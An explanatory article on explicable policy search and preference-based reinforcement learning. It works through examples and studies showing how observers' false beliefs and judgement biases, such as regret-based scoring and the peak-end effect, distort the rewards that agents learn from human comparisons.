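# Human biases in preference-based explicable policy search and their effect on learned behaviour

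## What is explicable behaviour, and how does an agent learn from comparisons?

Explicable behaviour, in robotics and automated planning, is behaviour that matches what a human observer expects of a machine. A robot that ignores these expectations may do its task well and still lose the trust of the people who work beside it. *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) proposed a training method in which people compare two stretches of behaviour and choose the one they expected more. Their answers are used to build a numerical model of their expectations, and the agent is then trained to balance meeting those expectations against doing its task. These people can be systematically wrong about the agent, and their errors then affect what the agent learns.

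Gong and Zhang introduce the problem with the example of a drone flying to a destination. In good weather it flies almost straight there, as an observer would expect. In a heavy wind that the observer doesn't know about, that route may be impossible, leaving a smooth curve or a zigzag. The curve is better because it needs fewer sharp turns, but the zigzag probably looks more natural to the observer because it resembles the flight she expected. Even if her reasoning is sound, not knowing about the wind is enough to make the better flight look odd to her.

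### Two models of one task

Researchers usually describe a task of this kind as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for the drone, its position and speed), a set of actions (what it does with its rotors) and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, high for reaching the destination and low for a crash. The process also includes a distribution over starting states and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The wind changes the transition function, because the same push of the rotors in the same place now carries the drone somewhere else.

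A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that earns a high total reward. Each run of a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

The drone example involves two such processes. They share the same states, actions, starting points and discount factor, but differ in their dynamics and rewards. The agent acts under the true domain dynamics, T_A, and has a reward, r_A, engineered by its designer. The observer has her own beliefs about the dynamics, T_H, and her own reward function, r_H, which expresses what she wants. She forms an expected policy, π_H, from T_H and r_H. In this example, T_A includes a gale and T_H includes still air, while r_A and r_H may be identical.

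The learner starts with only r_A and can estimate T_A by acting and recording what happens. T_H and r_H belong to the observer, and the learner can find out about them only from her reactions. To simplify the problem, Gong and Zhang assume that the observer watches without taking part in the task and knows the agent's goal. Her reward may still differ from the designer's, for example in how much a smooth ride matters, as long as she does not think the agent is doing an entirely different job.

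### Explicable, legible, predictable, interpretable

By 2018, researchers were using several terms inconsistently for behaviour that people can make sense of. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, distinguished between these terms. They define explicability as how close a plan is to what an observer who knows the goal expects, so a plan can be more or less explicable. In their example, a robot on a grid cannot move backwards, and the observer expects it to go straight to the goal. A detour is better for the robot because its arm sticks out and might hit the wall. In the observer's model of the robot, however, the detour is just a worse route, so she finds it inexplicable.

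A legible plan helps an observer who does not know the agent's goal to narrow down what it could be. If the robot on the grid has three possible targets ahead, it moves legibly by turning early towards one of them instead of staying on a stretch of path that could lead to any of them. Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* gives the example of a robot arm that reaches further to the right than it needs to, so that a bystander sees sooner that it is going for the right-hand object.

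This exaggeration makes motion somewhat less explicable. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) describe legible motion as a deliberate departure from what the observer would expect, and they limit how large that departure can be. In their studies with novice users, larger departures made the motion more legible up to this limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and users were less confident that they knew the robot's goal.

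Predictability is harder to distinguish from explicability. Chakraborti and colleagues call a plan predictable if it leaves few ways to continue. If an observer knows the goal and sees several equally short routes to it, all of them are explicable, but she cannot tell which one the robot will take. If the robot's first step leaves only one sensible way to finish, the plan is predictable as well. A plan can also be predictable without being explicable. Once the robot with the awkward arm has begun its detour, the observer may be able to tell exactly how it will continue and still find the route strange. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on the planning side of the subject, uses the term the same way and defines a predictability score that rises as the number of possible completions falls.

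Work on robot motion uses "predictability" in an older sense. In *Integrating Human Observer Inferences into Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) relate predictability to how an observer infers the motion from a known goal, and legibility to how the observer infers the goal from an observed motion. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) found experimentally that the two can contradict each other. Predictability in this sense is very close to what planners call explicability, so readers of both literatures need to check how each term is defined.

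An interpretable policy, by contrast, is one that a person can read, for instance because it is a short set of rules. In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use human feedback while training such policies. They note that among policies that perform equally well, some may be more intuitive or easier for a human to intervene in. Gong and Zhang point out that readable rules do not guarantee behaviour that makes sense to someone who only watches. For example, the drone's controller could be a single page of plain instructions, and its curved flight would still puzzle an observer who didn't know about the wind.

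### From the steps of a plan to a distribution of trajectories

The study of explicability began with plans: sequences of actions in a world without chance. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, consider a robot that has to darken a bright room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and if it has trouble moving about, breaking the bulbs may be cheapest. They ask the planner to minimise a sum of two terms:

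cost(plan) + α · distance(plan, plan that the human anticipates)

The weight α sets how much the agent pays to look sensible. In explicable policy search the reconciliation factor λ does the same work.

The second term is difficult to measure because nobody can inspect the human's model. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the distance with a score based on labels that people can report. They assume that an observer understands a plan by attaching a task to each step, and they count a step as inexplicable if she can attach none. The plan's score is the share of its steps that have a label. In one of their examples, a rover has to fill a storage area and observe two locations. It picks up a box and drives away from the storage area, which the observer can still interpret as a trip to make an observation. Then it drives back, and she can't attach a task to that step. A conditional random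 field (a statistical model for labelling sequences) learns from plans that people have labelled to predict the labels for new plans, and the planner uses these predictions to guide its search.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with a robot that built towers out of light and heavy blocks. The blocks looked alike to people, but the heavy ones took the robot more effort to lift, so its lowest-effort plan could look needlessly roundabout. Thirteen subjects labelled videos of eight building problems, each solved once by a planner that minimised effort and once by the explicable planner. The subjects could attach a task to 77.8% of the steps in the lowest-effort plans and 97.3% of the steps in the explicable ones. Their overall ratings averaged 6.92 out of ten for the lowest-effort plans and 9.65 for the explicable ones. The researchers had picked problems where inexplicable plans were likely,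 so the gap would presumably be narrower on an ordinary mix of tasks.

Chakraborti and colleagues object to the score itself, because a person may understand what a step is for and still not have expected it. The light bulb example supports this, since everyone understands how breaking a bulb darkens a room, even if they didn't expect it.

In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) returned to measuring the distance between plans. They assume that the human's model is available, compute the plans that would be optimal in it, and measure how far the robot's plan is from the nearest one. They use three distances. The first compares the sets of actions in the two plans and equals 1 minus the fraction of actions in either plan that occur in both. The second does the same for causal links, in which one action brings about a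 condition that another needs. The third compares the states that the two plans pass through, step by step. They then fit a regression to learn how the three distances relate to the scores that people give.

Their simulated car shows why more than one distance is needed. Observers expect the car to signal before it changes lane. A plan in which it signals afterwards contains the same actions, so the first distance between the two plans is zero, and only a measure that accounts for order can distinguish them.

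To build the human's model for the car, Kulkarni and colleagues asked twenty licensed drivers eight questions about how such a car should behave. The modeller wrote the majority's answers into the model and dropped two questions on which opinion was split. The regression accounted for about 90% of the variation in people's scores for the car and 75% for a delivery robot. In all thirteen test problems with the car, subjects scored the explicable plan above the most efficient one, and in seven of these the explicable plan was less efficient. The delivery robot's explicable plan was less efficient whenever there were drinks to carry, because people thought it risky to put a cup on the same tray as an electronic device, so the robot had to make separate trips.

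These results show that a planner can make its behaviour more explicable by accepting a measurable increase in plan cost. We learn less from them about any particular observer, because the model of the car describes a driver who agrees with the majority on every question, and such a person may not exist. Chakraborti and colleagues raise this doubt about all mental models learned from a crowd, since people's expectations of complex tasks can differ vastly. Kulkarni and colleagues caution that the human's model can serve only as a guide, since it may contain plans that the robot cannot carry out, or can carry out only at a prohibitive cost.

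Other work converts the distance into a probability. In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), the observer considers several models the agent might be following, plus the possibility that none of them explains its behaviour. The less probable that last possibility is, the more explicable the behaviour. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) shows how the earlier distance-based scores fit into this scheme. Unlike a score based on distance alone, explicability in this scheme also depends on what other plans lie close to the expected ones.

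In a gusty wind, the same policy produces a different flight each time, so explicability depends on comparing the distribution of trajectories the agent produces with the distribution the observer expects. Gong and Zhang score a policy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. This extends explicability to environments with random outcomes and continuous states and actions. They also let r_H differ from r_A, whereas earlier work on planning had dealt only with differences in the dynamics. Their approach still requires a way to find out what the observer expects.

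### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most people can watch two short clips and choose one, though few could write down a policy or put a probability on a flight path. Preference-based reinforcement learning therefore runs in a loop, learning a reward function from people's comparisons of segments and training a policy on that function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works with deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots.

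1. The agent acts under its present policy, and the system cuts pairs of segments out of the trajectories.
2. A person watches each pair and picks one segment, calls the two equally good, or says that she cannot compare them. In the last case the pair drops out of the data.
3. A neural network, the reward model, adjusts its estimates so that the chosen segments receive a higher total reward than the rejected ones.
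4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the estimated reward, and the new policy supplies new trajectories for step 1.

In practice, the steps run at the same time. Christiano and colleagues used clips lasting one to two seconds, and their contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, so each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. With about an hour of feedback, the method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a satisfactory reward function.

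The third step rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. Write R₁ for the sum of the estimated rewards over the first segment and R₂ for the sum over the second. The probability that a person chooses the first is

P(first) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, P(first) is e² / (e² + e), so the model predicts that people choose the first segment about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 102 and 101 would give the same probability. The absolute level of the reward therefore cannot be determined from people's answers, which is why Christiano and colleagues normalise the estimates to an average of zero. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

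To fit the reward, the learner minimises a cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each answer. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chooses the first segment, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if she chooses the second. Each answer also pushes the two totals apart or together by an amount proportional to the probability the model gave to the other answer. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so surprising answers change the reward more. When many people judge a single pair, the pushes cancel once the predicted share of choices equals the observed share, which is the learner's only standard of correctness.

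The plain formula implies that people almost never err when the difference between the totals is large, but people sometimes click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random. For totals of 2 and 1, this lowers the predicted probability of choosing the higher total from 0.73 to 0.71, and the probability never exceeds 0.95 for any difference. They also train several reward models on different samples of the answers and ask people about the pairs on which these models disagree most. They call this way of choosing questions a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the results worse.

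Early in training an agent moves at random, and clips of random movement are hard to judge. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore lets the agent explore before anyone watches it, rewarding it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first clips people see show varied and coherent behaviour. The rewards stored with the agent's past experience also go out of date each time the reward model changes, which is why Christiano and colleagues used training algorithms that discard old experience. *PEBBLE* instead keeps all the experience and relabels it with rewards from the latest model, and Lee and colleagues report that the agent then learns from fewer answers. Gong and Zhang use the same relabelling.

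### "Which do you prefer?" and "which did you expect?"

Christiano and colleagues asked contractors which clip was better. Gong and Zhang use the same method but ask observers which of two segments they expected more. The formula is unchanged, but the learner now fits a surrogate reward u_H, whose sum over a trajectory represents how strongly the human expects it, instead of a reward that measures how good a segment is. In the worked example, totals of 2 and 1 would then mean that the observer considers the first trajectory e (about 2.7) times as likely as the second. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a related formula to compare two trajectories, replacing the exponentiated reward with the trajectory's likelihood under the agent's own policy.

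Asking a person which behaviour she expects and asking which she prefers can produce opposite answers. Someone who thinks a household robot is clumsy will expect it to spill the coffee but prefer that it did not. Her expectation combines what she thinks the agent will try to do with how she thinks the world will respond, so it depends explicitly on T_H. Her preference is supposed to reveal only r_H, but her beliefs about the agent often affect it too. The observer's errors are therefore part of what a learner is meant to capture when it asks for expectations, but they may also enter preference data undetected.

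### Bias, noise and where a bias can sit

The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for random mistakes, because it assumes that a person picks better options more often but not always. This assumption is called noisy rationality. Bias, by contrast, is a systematic error that pushes answers in one direction. Gong (2022), in *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, follows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in distinguishing bias, which shifts the average judgement, from noise, which makes judgements vary.

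In the worked example, random errors and shared misconceptions affect the learner differently. Suppose that well-informed people would choose the first segment 73 times in 100, and that the learner uses the plain formula. If one answer in ten is random, the share falls to 71 in 100 and the fitted difference shrinks from 1 to about 0.9. The learner still ranks the segments correctly, and more answers make that ranking more reliable. Now suppose instead that a shared misconception leads people to choose the first segment only 27 times in 100. The fitted difference is then −1, and the learner ranks the segments the wrong way round. More answers make this estimate more precise but no more correct. Allowing for random clicks, as Christiano and colleagues did, does not help because these errors are not random.

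An observer may pick the zigzag over the curve because she believes the air is still, because she dislikes wide turns, or because she has not thought either flight through far enough to see where it leads. The recorded answer is the same in each case, but the bias comes from her belief about the dynamics in the first, her reward in the second, and the way she computes a judgement from the two in the third. Gong names all three as possible sources.

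This line of work has mostly studied people's beliefs about the agent's dynamics. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a passenger in an autonomous car that changes lane with sharp, precise movements. The car senses and steers better than she does, and the manoeuvre may be the best one available. But she assumes the car has the same driving abilities as she does, so the manoeuvre seems reckless to her.

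The human's reward function is a more doubtful source of bias than her beliefs, though Gong and Zhang's workshop paper, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, lists both. A passenger who values a gentle ride more than the designer did has an r_H that differs from r_A, but she has made no mistake. Calling the difference a bias treats the designer's reward as the correct one. The term "bias" fits better when the reward she applies to a two-second clip differs from what she would want after some thought.

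A bias in the computation can mislead an observer who has everything else right. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest the example of a person who looks only a few moves ahead. A detour that only helps on the tenth step will always seem pointless to her, however well she knows the robot and whatever she wants from it. Noisy rationality does not describe her, because her errors are all in the same direction. Almost all of the work Chakraborti and colleagues surveyed assumed that observers reason perfectly. Gong and Zhang relax this assumption to noisy rationality and leave observers whose computation is biased to future work.

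## Why does a false belief about the agent change which trajectory a person prefers?

A person's beliefs about the dynamics, T_H, affect which of two complete trajectories she prefers if she judges whether the agent chose well. To judge that, she has to consider what else could have happened, and for that she relies on T_H. If she only adds up the good and bad things she saw, T_H has no influence on her answer. She may have been wrong about the ice on the road, but she has now seen the robot reach its goal.

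### Judging outcomes and judging decisions

Christiano and colleagues built the first kind of judgement into their learner. It scores a segment by its summed reward, known as the partial return, which doesn't include transition probabilities. So two people with the same r_H but opposite beliefs about ice would give every segment the same score.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people judge clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards within a clip. They describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. Because the scrape is penalised and the crash would come after the clip ends, the first clip has the higher partial return, though few viewers would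 choose it.

Their alternative scores a segment by its regret, meaning how far the agent's actions fell short of the best ones available. The definition uses two standard quantities. V\*(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards under the best policy. Q\*(s, a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a and follows the best policy afterwards. The difference Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), known as the advantage, is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Regret adds up the shortfalls:

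regret = [V\*(s₀) − Q\*(s₀, a₀)] + [V\*(s₁) − Q\*(s₁, a₁)] + …

The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that negative regret replaces the summed reward. V\* and Q\* are averages over possible futures, so calculating them requires transition probabilities. Knox and colleagues assume the person can tell good actions from bad ones, and they accept that this is less true where she has less expertise. If she calculates with T_H instead of T_A, she may assign regret to actions that were in fact the best available.

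In another of their examples, an agent can play safe and receive 0, or take an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The bet is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, and −0.5 if it is 9. Someone who ranks outcomes without error puts winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing with either prize, so we can't tell from her answers whether the agent should bet. Someone who ranks decisions prefers the bet when the prize is 11, even if the clip shows it losing, and prefers playing safe when the prize is 9, even to a clip in which the bet wins.

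To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues used a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van gains 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and loses a small amount for every move. Participants learned the rules from instructions and by driving the van themselves, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still leaned towards the clip that had improved the van's position more.

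On answers not used for fitting, the regret model's average cross-entropy loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the typical answer a probability of about 57%, and 0.62 to about 54%, so neither model predicts individual choices well. The choice of model had a larger effect on the learned policies. With many answers, both models led to near-optimal driving, but with few answers the regret model did so more often. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial-return learner, and without it that learner's policy did worse than random movement.

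These participants had just learned the true dynamics, and nothing in the game happened by chance. The data therefore support the claim that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, but they cannot show what people do when their beliefs are false. The partial-return model also remains in wide use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) calls it appealing because learning a reward with it is simpler and so much research already builds on it. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, of which preference-based reinforcement learning is a common form.)

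### A route over ice and a route over sand

Suppose that a robot has to choose between two routes at a fork and cannot turn back. Each step costs 1, the goal gives 10, and a fall costs 10 and ends the trip. The ice route takes 4 steps and the sand route 8. The ice is in fact safe, so the returns are 10 − 4 = 6 and 10 − 8 = 2. The observer has the same reward function, but she believes that the ice route ends in a fall half the time, on the last step. For her, taking the ice is worth

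½ · (10 − 4) + ½ · (−10 − 4) = −4

and taking the sand is worth 2.

She now watches both trips to the end. If she judges the decision at the fork, the sand has a regret of 0 and the ice a regret of 2 − (−4) = 6, so she picks the sand with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or about 0.998. If she judges by outcomes, the ice scores 4 higher, and she picks the sand with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.018. The clips and the reward function are the same in both cases.

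She still distrusts the ice after seeing the robot cross it, because someone who thinks half of all crossings succeed can put one success down to luck. Ten safe crossings in a row would be harder to explain, since she would expect that only about one time in a thousand. The regret model treats the person's beliefs as fixed, so it leaves out how watching crossings might change them.

In practice, most clips end before the task is over, which gives a person's beliefs a second way to affect her choice. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards they saw and V(s_T), their own estimate of the rewards still to come from the last state. V may be wrong because it reflects what the person believes about the future.

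Suppose both clips stop after two steps, when the reward on each route totals −2. From the ice, the observer expects two more steps and an even chance of gaining or losing 10, for an expected reward of −2. From the sand, she expects six more steps and the goal, for a reward of 4. Her totals are −4 for the ice and 2 for the sand, so she again picks the sand with probability 0.998.

| How she scores a clip | Whole trips: ice / sand | Chance of picking sand | First two steps: ice / sand | Chance of picking sand |
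|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 6 / 2 | 0.018 | −2 / −2 | 0.5 |
| Bootstrapped return | 6 / 2 | 0.018 | −4 / 2 | 0.998 |
| Minus regret | −6 / 0 | 0.998 | −6 / 0 | 0.998 |

For whole trips, a false belief changes her preference only if she judges the decision. Knox and colleagues point out that the regret and partial-return models agree when both segments start in the same state, run until the task is over and involve no chance. The trips over ice and sand meet all three conditions in reality, but the observer believes the last one fails because she thinks the outcome of crossing the ice depends on chance.

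Some evidence suggests that people look ahead in this way. Marklund and Van Roy note that when Christiano and colleagues fitted a partial-return model to human answers, the learned rewards also reflected rewards that people expected after the clip.

### How the belief turns into a reward

Consider a learner that uses the true dynamics and assumes that the observer knows them too. Suppose it already has the step cost and the values of the goal and a fall, and only has to find the extra reward or penalty for each ice cell. The observer picks the sand 998 times in 1,000, so the fitted score of the ice route has to be 6 below that of the sand, at −4. Under the true dynamics the ice never causes a fall, so the ice route scores 6 before any adjustment. To bring that down to −4, the learner has to fit a total penalty of 10 over four cells, or about 2.5 per cell.

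The learner infers that she dislikes ice, but she only wants the robot not to fall. The data don't reveal the mistake, because the penalty predicts her answers perfectly. Gong calls a reward learned this way a "biased" version of the person's objectives. In this example, the reward has the right sign everywhere except on ice, where it should be neutral. In experiments by Gong and Zhang, however, ignoring the belief reversed what the agent learned.

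On the original map, the agent will now take the sand for a return of 2 instead of 6, which is at least what the observer expected. On a second map, the ice route is 3 cells long and the sand route is 9. The ice is coated with grit, and the observer knows it is safe. The ice route is worth 7 and the sand route 1, and she values them correctly. With the learned penalty, the ice scores 10 − 3 − 7.5 = −0.5 and the sand still scores 1. The agent therefore takes the sand and gives up a return of 6, although the observer no longer holds the belief that produced the penalty. On any map, it will cross the ice only if the sand route is more than 3.5 times as long as the ice route.

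With the learned penalty, the robot can also cross ice that she expects it to avoid. Suppose one route crosses a single cell of ice, which she still distrusts, and the other crosses sand and is worth 5. She values the ice route at ½ · 9 + ½ · (−11) = −1, so she expects the robot to take the sand. The learned reward values the ice route at 6.5, so the robot crosses the ice. The penalty grows with the number of ice cells but her fear of falling does not, so a penalty that matches her fear on the map where she gave her answers can be too small for a single cell.

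Marklund and Van Roy derive the general version of this error. With unlimited answers based on regret, a learner can infer the advantage the person assigns to every action under T_H. If it assumes that she is right about the dynamics, it looks for a reward function that gives the same advantages under T_A. The policy that maximises this reward is optimal under her beliefs but may perform poorly in the real environment.

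In one example, a robot is looking for treasure on a grid. The person thinks the grid wraps around, so that if the robot left on the left side, it would reappear on the right, next to the treasure. She therefore prefers a clip in which it heads left. The learner's model correctly includes a wall on the left, so the learner estimates from her choice that she places a high value on moving into the wall.

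A partial-return learner makes a related mistake even when people's beliefs are correct. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that when people judge by regret, the learner acquires their advantage function and treats it as a reward. The paper also shows that this does surprisingly little harm. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the agent maximises its total by always taking the best action. If the advantages are exact, the set of optimal policies stays the same. Training even becomes easier, because the immediate reward already contains the information about the future that the agent would otherwise have to discover.

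This helps explain why partial-return learners work as well as they do, but the explanation depends on the person's beliefs. If she works out the advantages under T_H, the best actions under T_H have an advantage of 0, and the agent will take them whatever the real dynamics are. Training for longer in the real environment does not correct the error. Knox and colleagues mention that one reason to learn a reward function is that it may generalise better when the dynamics change. An advantage function treated as a reward loses this benefit because it already incorporates a particular set of dynamics.

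Small errors in the estimated advantages can also matter. If a loop of actions has a positive total, the agent can repeat it forever and never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared using the estimates as a reward with taking the action with the highest estimate. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better.

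### Learning what the person expects to happen next

Marklund and Van Roy address this by learning V alongside the reward. In the treasure example, V is high at the left edge because the person thinks the treasure is near, so the reward for moving left can stay at its correct low level. They prove that this separation works if some reward function represents what she wants in the long run, and if she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following from it.

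One test of this used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two gave different answers when they compared short clips, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. The typical error fell to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, after roughly 15,000 comparisons. Learning went faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the person's estimates of the future then cancel out.

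The method depends on people judging clips by what happened and what they expect to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy find that if people instead judge decisions by regret, using false beliefs, none of the three learners recovers the right reward in general. The complete trips over ice and sand are an example. Once the robot has arrived, there is no future left for V to describe, so the learner can only fit the observer's distrust of the ice by changing the reward.

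Their model also applies to steps that a person values for what they lead to. Someone who only wants to win at chess will often prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen. A learner that ignores how she expects the game to continue may infer that she values capturing queens for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice, in which a clip's appeal depends on the rewards in it and those the person expects afterwards.

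### Beliefs about how well the agent will act

The regret model contains another assumption, which is that the agent will act as well as possible once the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace it with whatever policy the person imagines the agent will follow after training, π_belief. The score of a segment becomes

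S = Σ γᵗ · A^π_belief(s_t, a_t)

where A^π_belief is the advantage calculated for that imagined policy and γ is the discount factor. The score goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as before, multiplied by a number α that sets how consistently people pick the higher score. If the person imagines perfect behaviour, this is the regret model again.

π_belief describes the agent's future choices, whereas T_H describes what happens when it makes them. The distinction can be hard to draw in practice. An observer who expects a fall may think that the ice is treacherous or that the robot is bad at walking on it, and in both cases she values the route at −4. For the same reason, a person's doubts about an agent's abilities can distort a learned reward just as a mistake about the road can.

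Dandekar and colleagues also define the ideal belief for a person to hold as one that leads to the best policy the agent can reach by training on answers about the given clips, rather than as the truth about the environment. In their example, a car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer one well away from it. A flawless drive along the edge looks better on video, but if the car that learns from this preference cannot repeat the drive exactly, it may go over the cliff, so it would have been better to choose the longer road. Assuming that the agent will behave perfectly is ideal if there are unlimited answers without noise and the agent can carry out an optimal policy.

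They then bound the damage from a wrong belief. Let δ be the error in the person's estimate of how good one action is in one state, measured against the ideal belief, and let J be the expected total reward of a policy, with later rewards discounted. Then

J(policy from her answers) ≥ J(policy from ideal answers) − δ / (1 − γ)

A small error may leave her ranking of the actions unchanged, and then the policy stays the same. If it does change the ranking, the agent takes a worse action in that one state. Each visit to the state lowers the return by at most δ, and the discounted number of visits cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can therefore lower the return by at most 10. With several errors, the bound uses the largest, and a tighter version weights each error by how often the agent visits the state.

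The proof assumes single-step clips, noise-free answers and a policy that stores each state separately and follows every answer. A second version allows noisy answers. Neither version covers neural networks, in which a change in one state can alter behaviour in others. The proof also treats the values in the ideal belief as the returns that the trained policy achieves. This is true if the ideal person's beliefs about the agent are accurate, but the definition requires only that her answers lead to the best policy. For instance, someone who thinks a risky action is only slightly worse than a safe one may give ideal answers while badly underestimating the risk. The distance between her belief and a wrong one is then a poor measure of the real loss.

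Dandekar and colleagues examined the effect of mismatched beliefs in a simulated seven-by-seven grid with two cliff cells on the direct route to the goal. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and a simulated labeller answered based on an assumed share, which could be wrong. They trained the agent on comparisons among 100 random trajectories, repeated the training with 20 random seeds, and reported the average returns.

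| Share of random moves the labeller assumed | Agent with 0% random moves | Agent with 10% | Agent with 30% | Agent with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The accurate labeller produced the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent with 10% random moves, which earned 3.11 with a labeller who assumed it was perfect and 1.47 with one who knew the truth. Returns also do not fall steadily as the mismatch grows, so the experiment supports a general tendency more than a precise rule. Dandekar and colleagues stress the danger of overconfidence, where the agent learns to walk close to the cliff and falls off. However, the largest loss in the table came from underestimating the agent. An agent that never slipped earned 7.92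 with an accurate labeller and only 1.71 with one who thought it moved at random 30% of the time.

A driving-simulator study tested whether false beliefs about an agent affect real people. One group first watched a video of a car that obeyed traffic laws and safely overtook a slower car. A second group watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

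Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015 after correcting for multiple comparisons). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In random pairs of people, one from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

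The partial-return model cannot easily explain this result, because the groups compared clips from the same set and an earlier video does not change the rewards in a clip. The model could explain it only if the video had changed what people wanted, which is possible because a crash may make anyone care more about safety, whatever they think of the car. To check that the videos had affected beliefs about the car itself, the researchers asked participants which skills it still needed to learn and had the language model GPT-4 rate the replies for safety. The ratings were lower after the crash video. This is good evidence that beliefs changed, but a general sense of alarm may still have caused some of the change in preferences. The researchers did not train a car on these preferences, which they say would take many more comparisons.

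## What other systematic errors enter comparisons of trajectories?

A person who knows exactly how an agent and its surroundings work can still make systematic errors when she compares clips. She may remember the end of a clip better than its beginning, or miss something the camera didn't show. The wording of the question or the order of the clips may also affect her answer. A learner that treats her answers as accurate builds these errors into the reward, as it does with errors caused by a false belief about the dynamics.

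### The end of a clip

Psychologists have found that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, a pattern called the peak-end rule. *PREFAB* (2026), a paper on how people annotate their own emotions, cites evidence that the rule strongly influences annotations made afterwards. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) argues that people are prone to the same error when they watch videos of an agent, because they remember the later parts better. The standard learner instead assumes that people add up all the steps with equal weight.

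To simulate this error, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, use a "myopic" rater who scores a clip of H steps by

γ^(H−1) · r₁ + … + γ · r_(H−1) + r_H

with γ = 0.9. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten then carry 65% of the weight and the first 25 only 7%.

Suppose every clip shows a robot fetching a cup from start to finish. In one clip, the robot jolts the cup throughout the first half, for a reward of −4, and sets it down neatly in the second half, for a reward of 3. In the other, it carries the cup gently, for a reward of 0 in the first half and 2 in the second. The true totals are −1 and 2, but the myopic rater scores the clips at about 1.0 and 0.7 and chooses the one with the jolted cup. A learner that weights all steps equally can fit the rater's choice only by giving jolts a small penalty or neat endings a very large reward, and the robot will keep jolting the cup.

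The damage depends on how the system cuts the clips. If they start at random points, jolting will come early in some clips and late in others. People will then give it about the same weight, on average, as any other behaviour, and the error will act more like noise.

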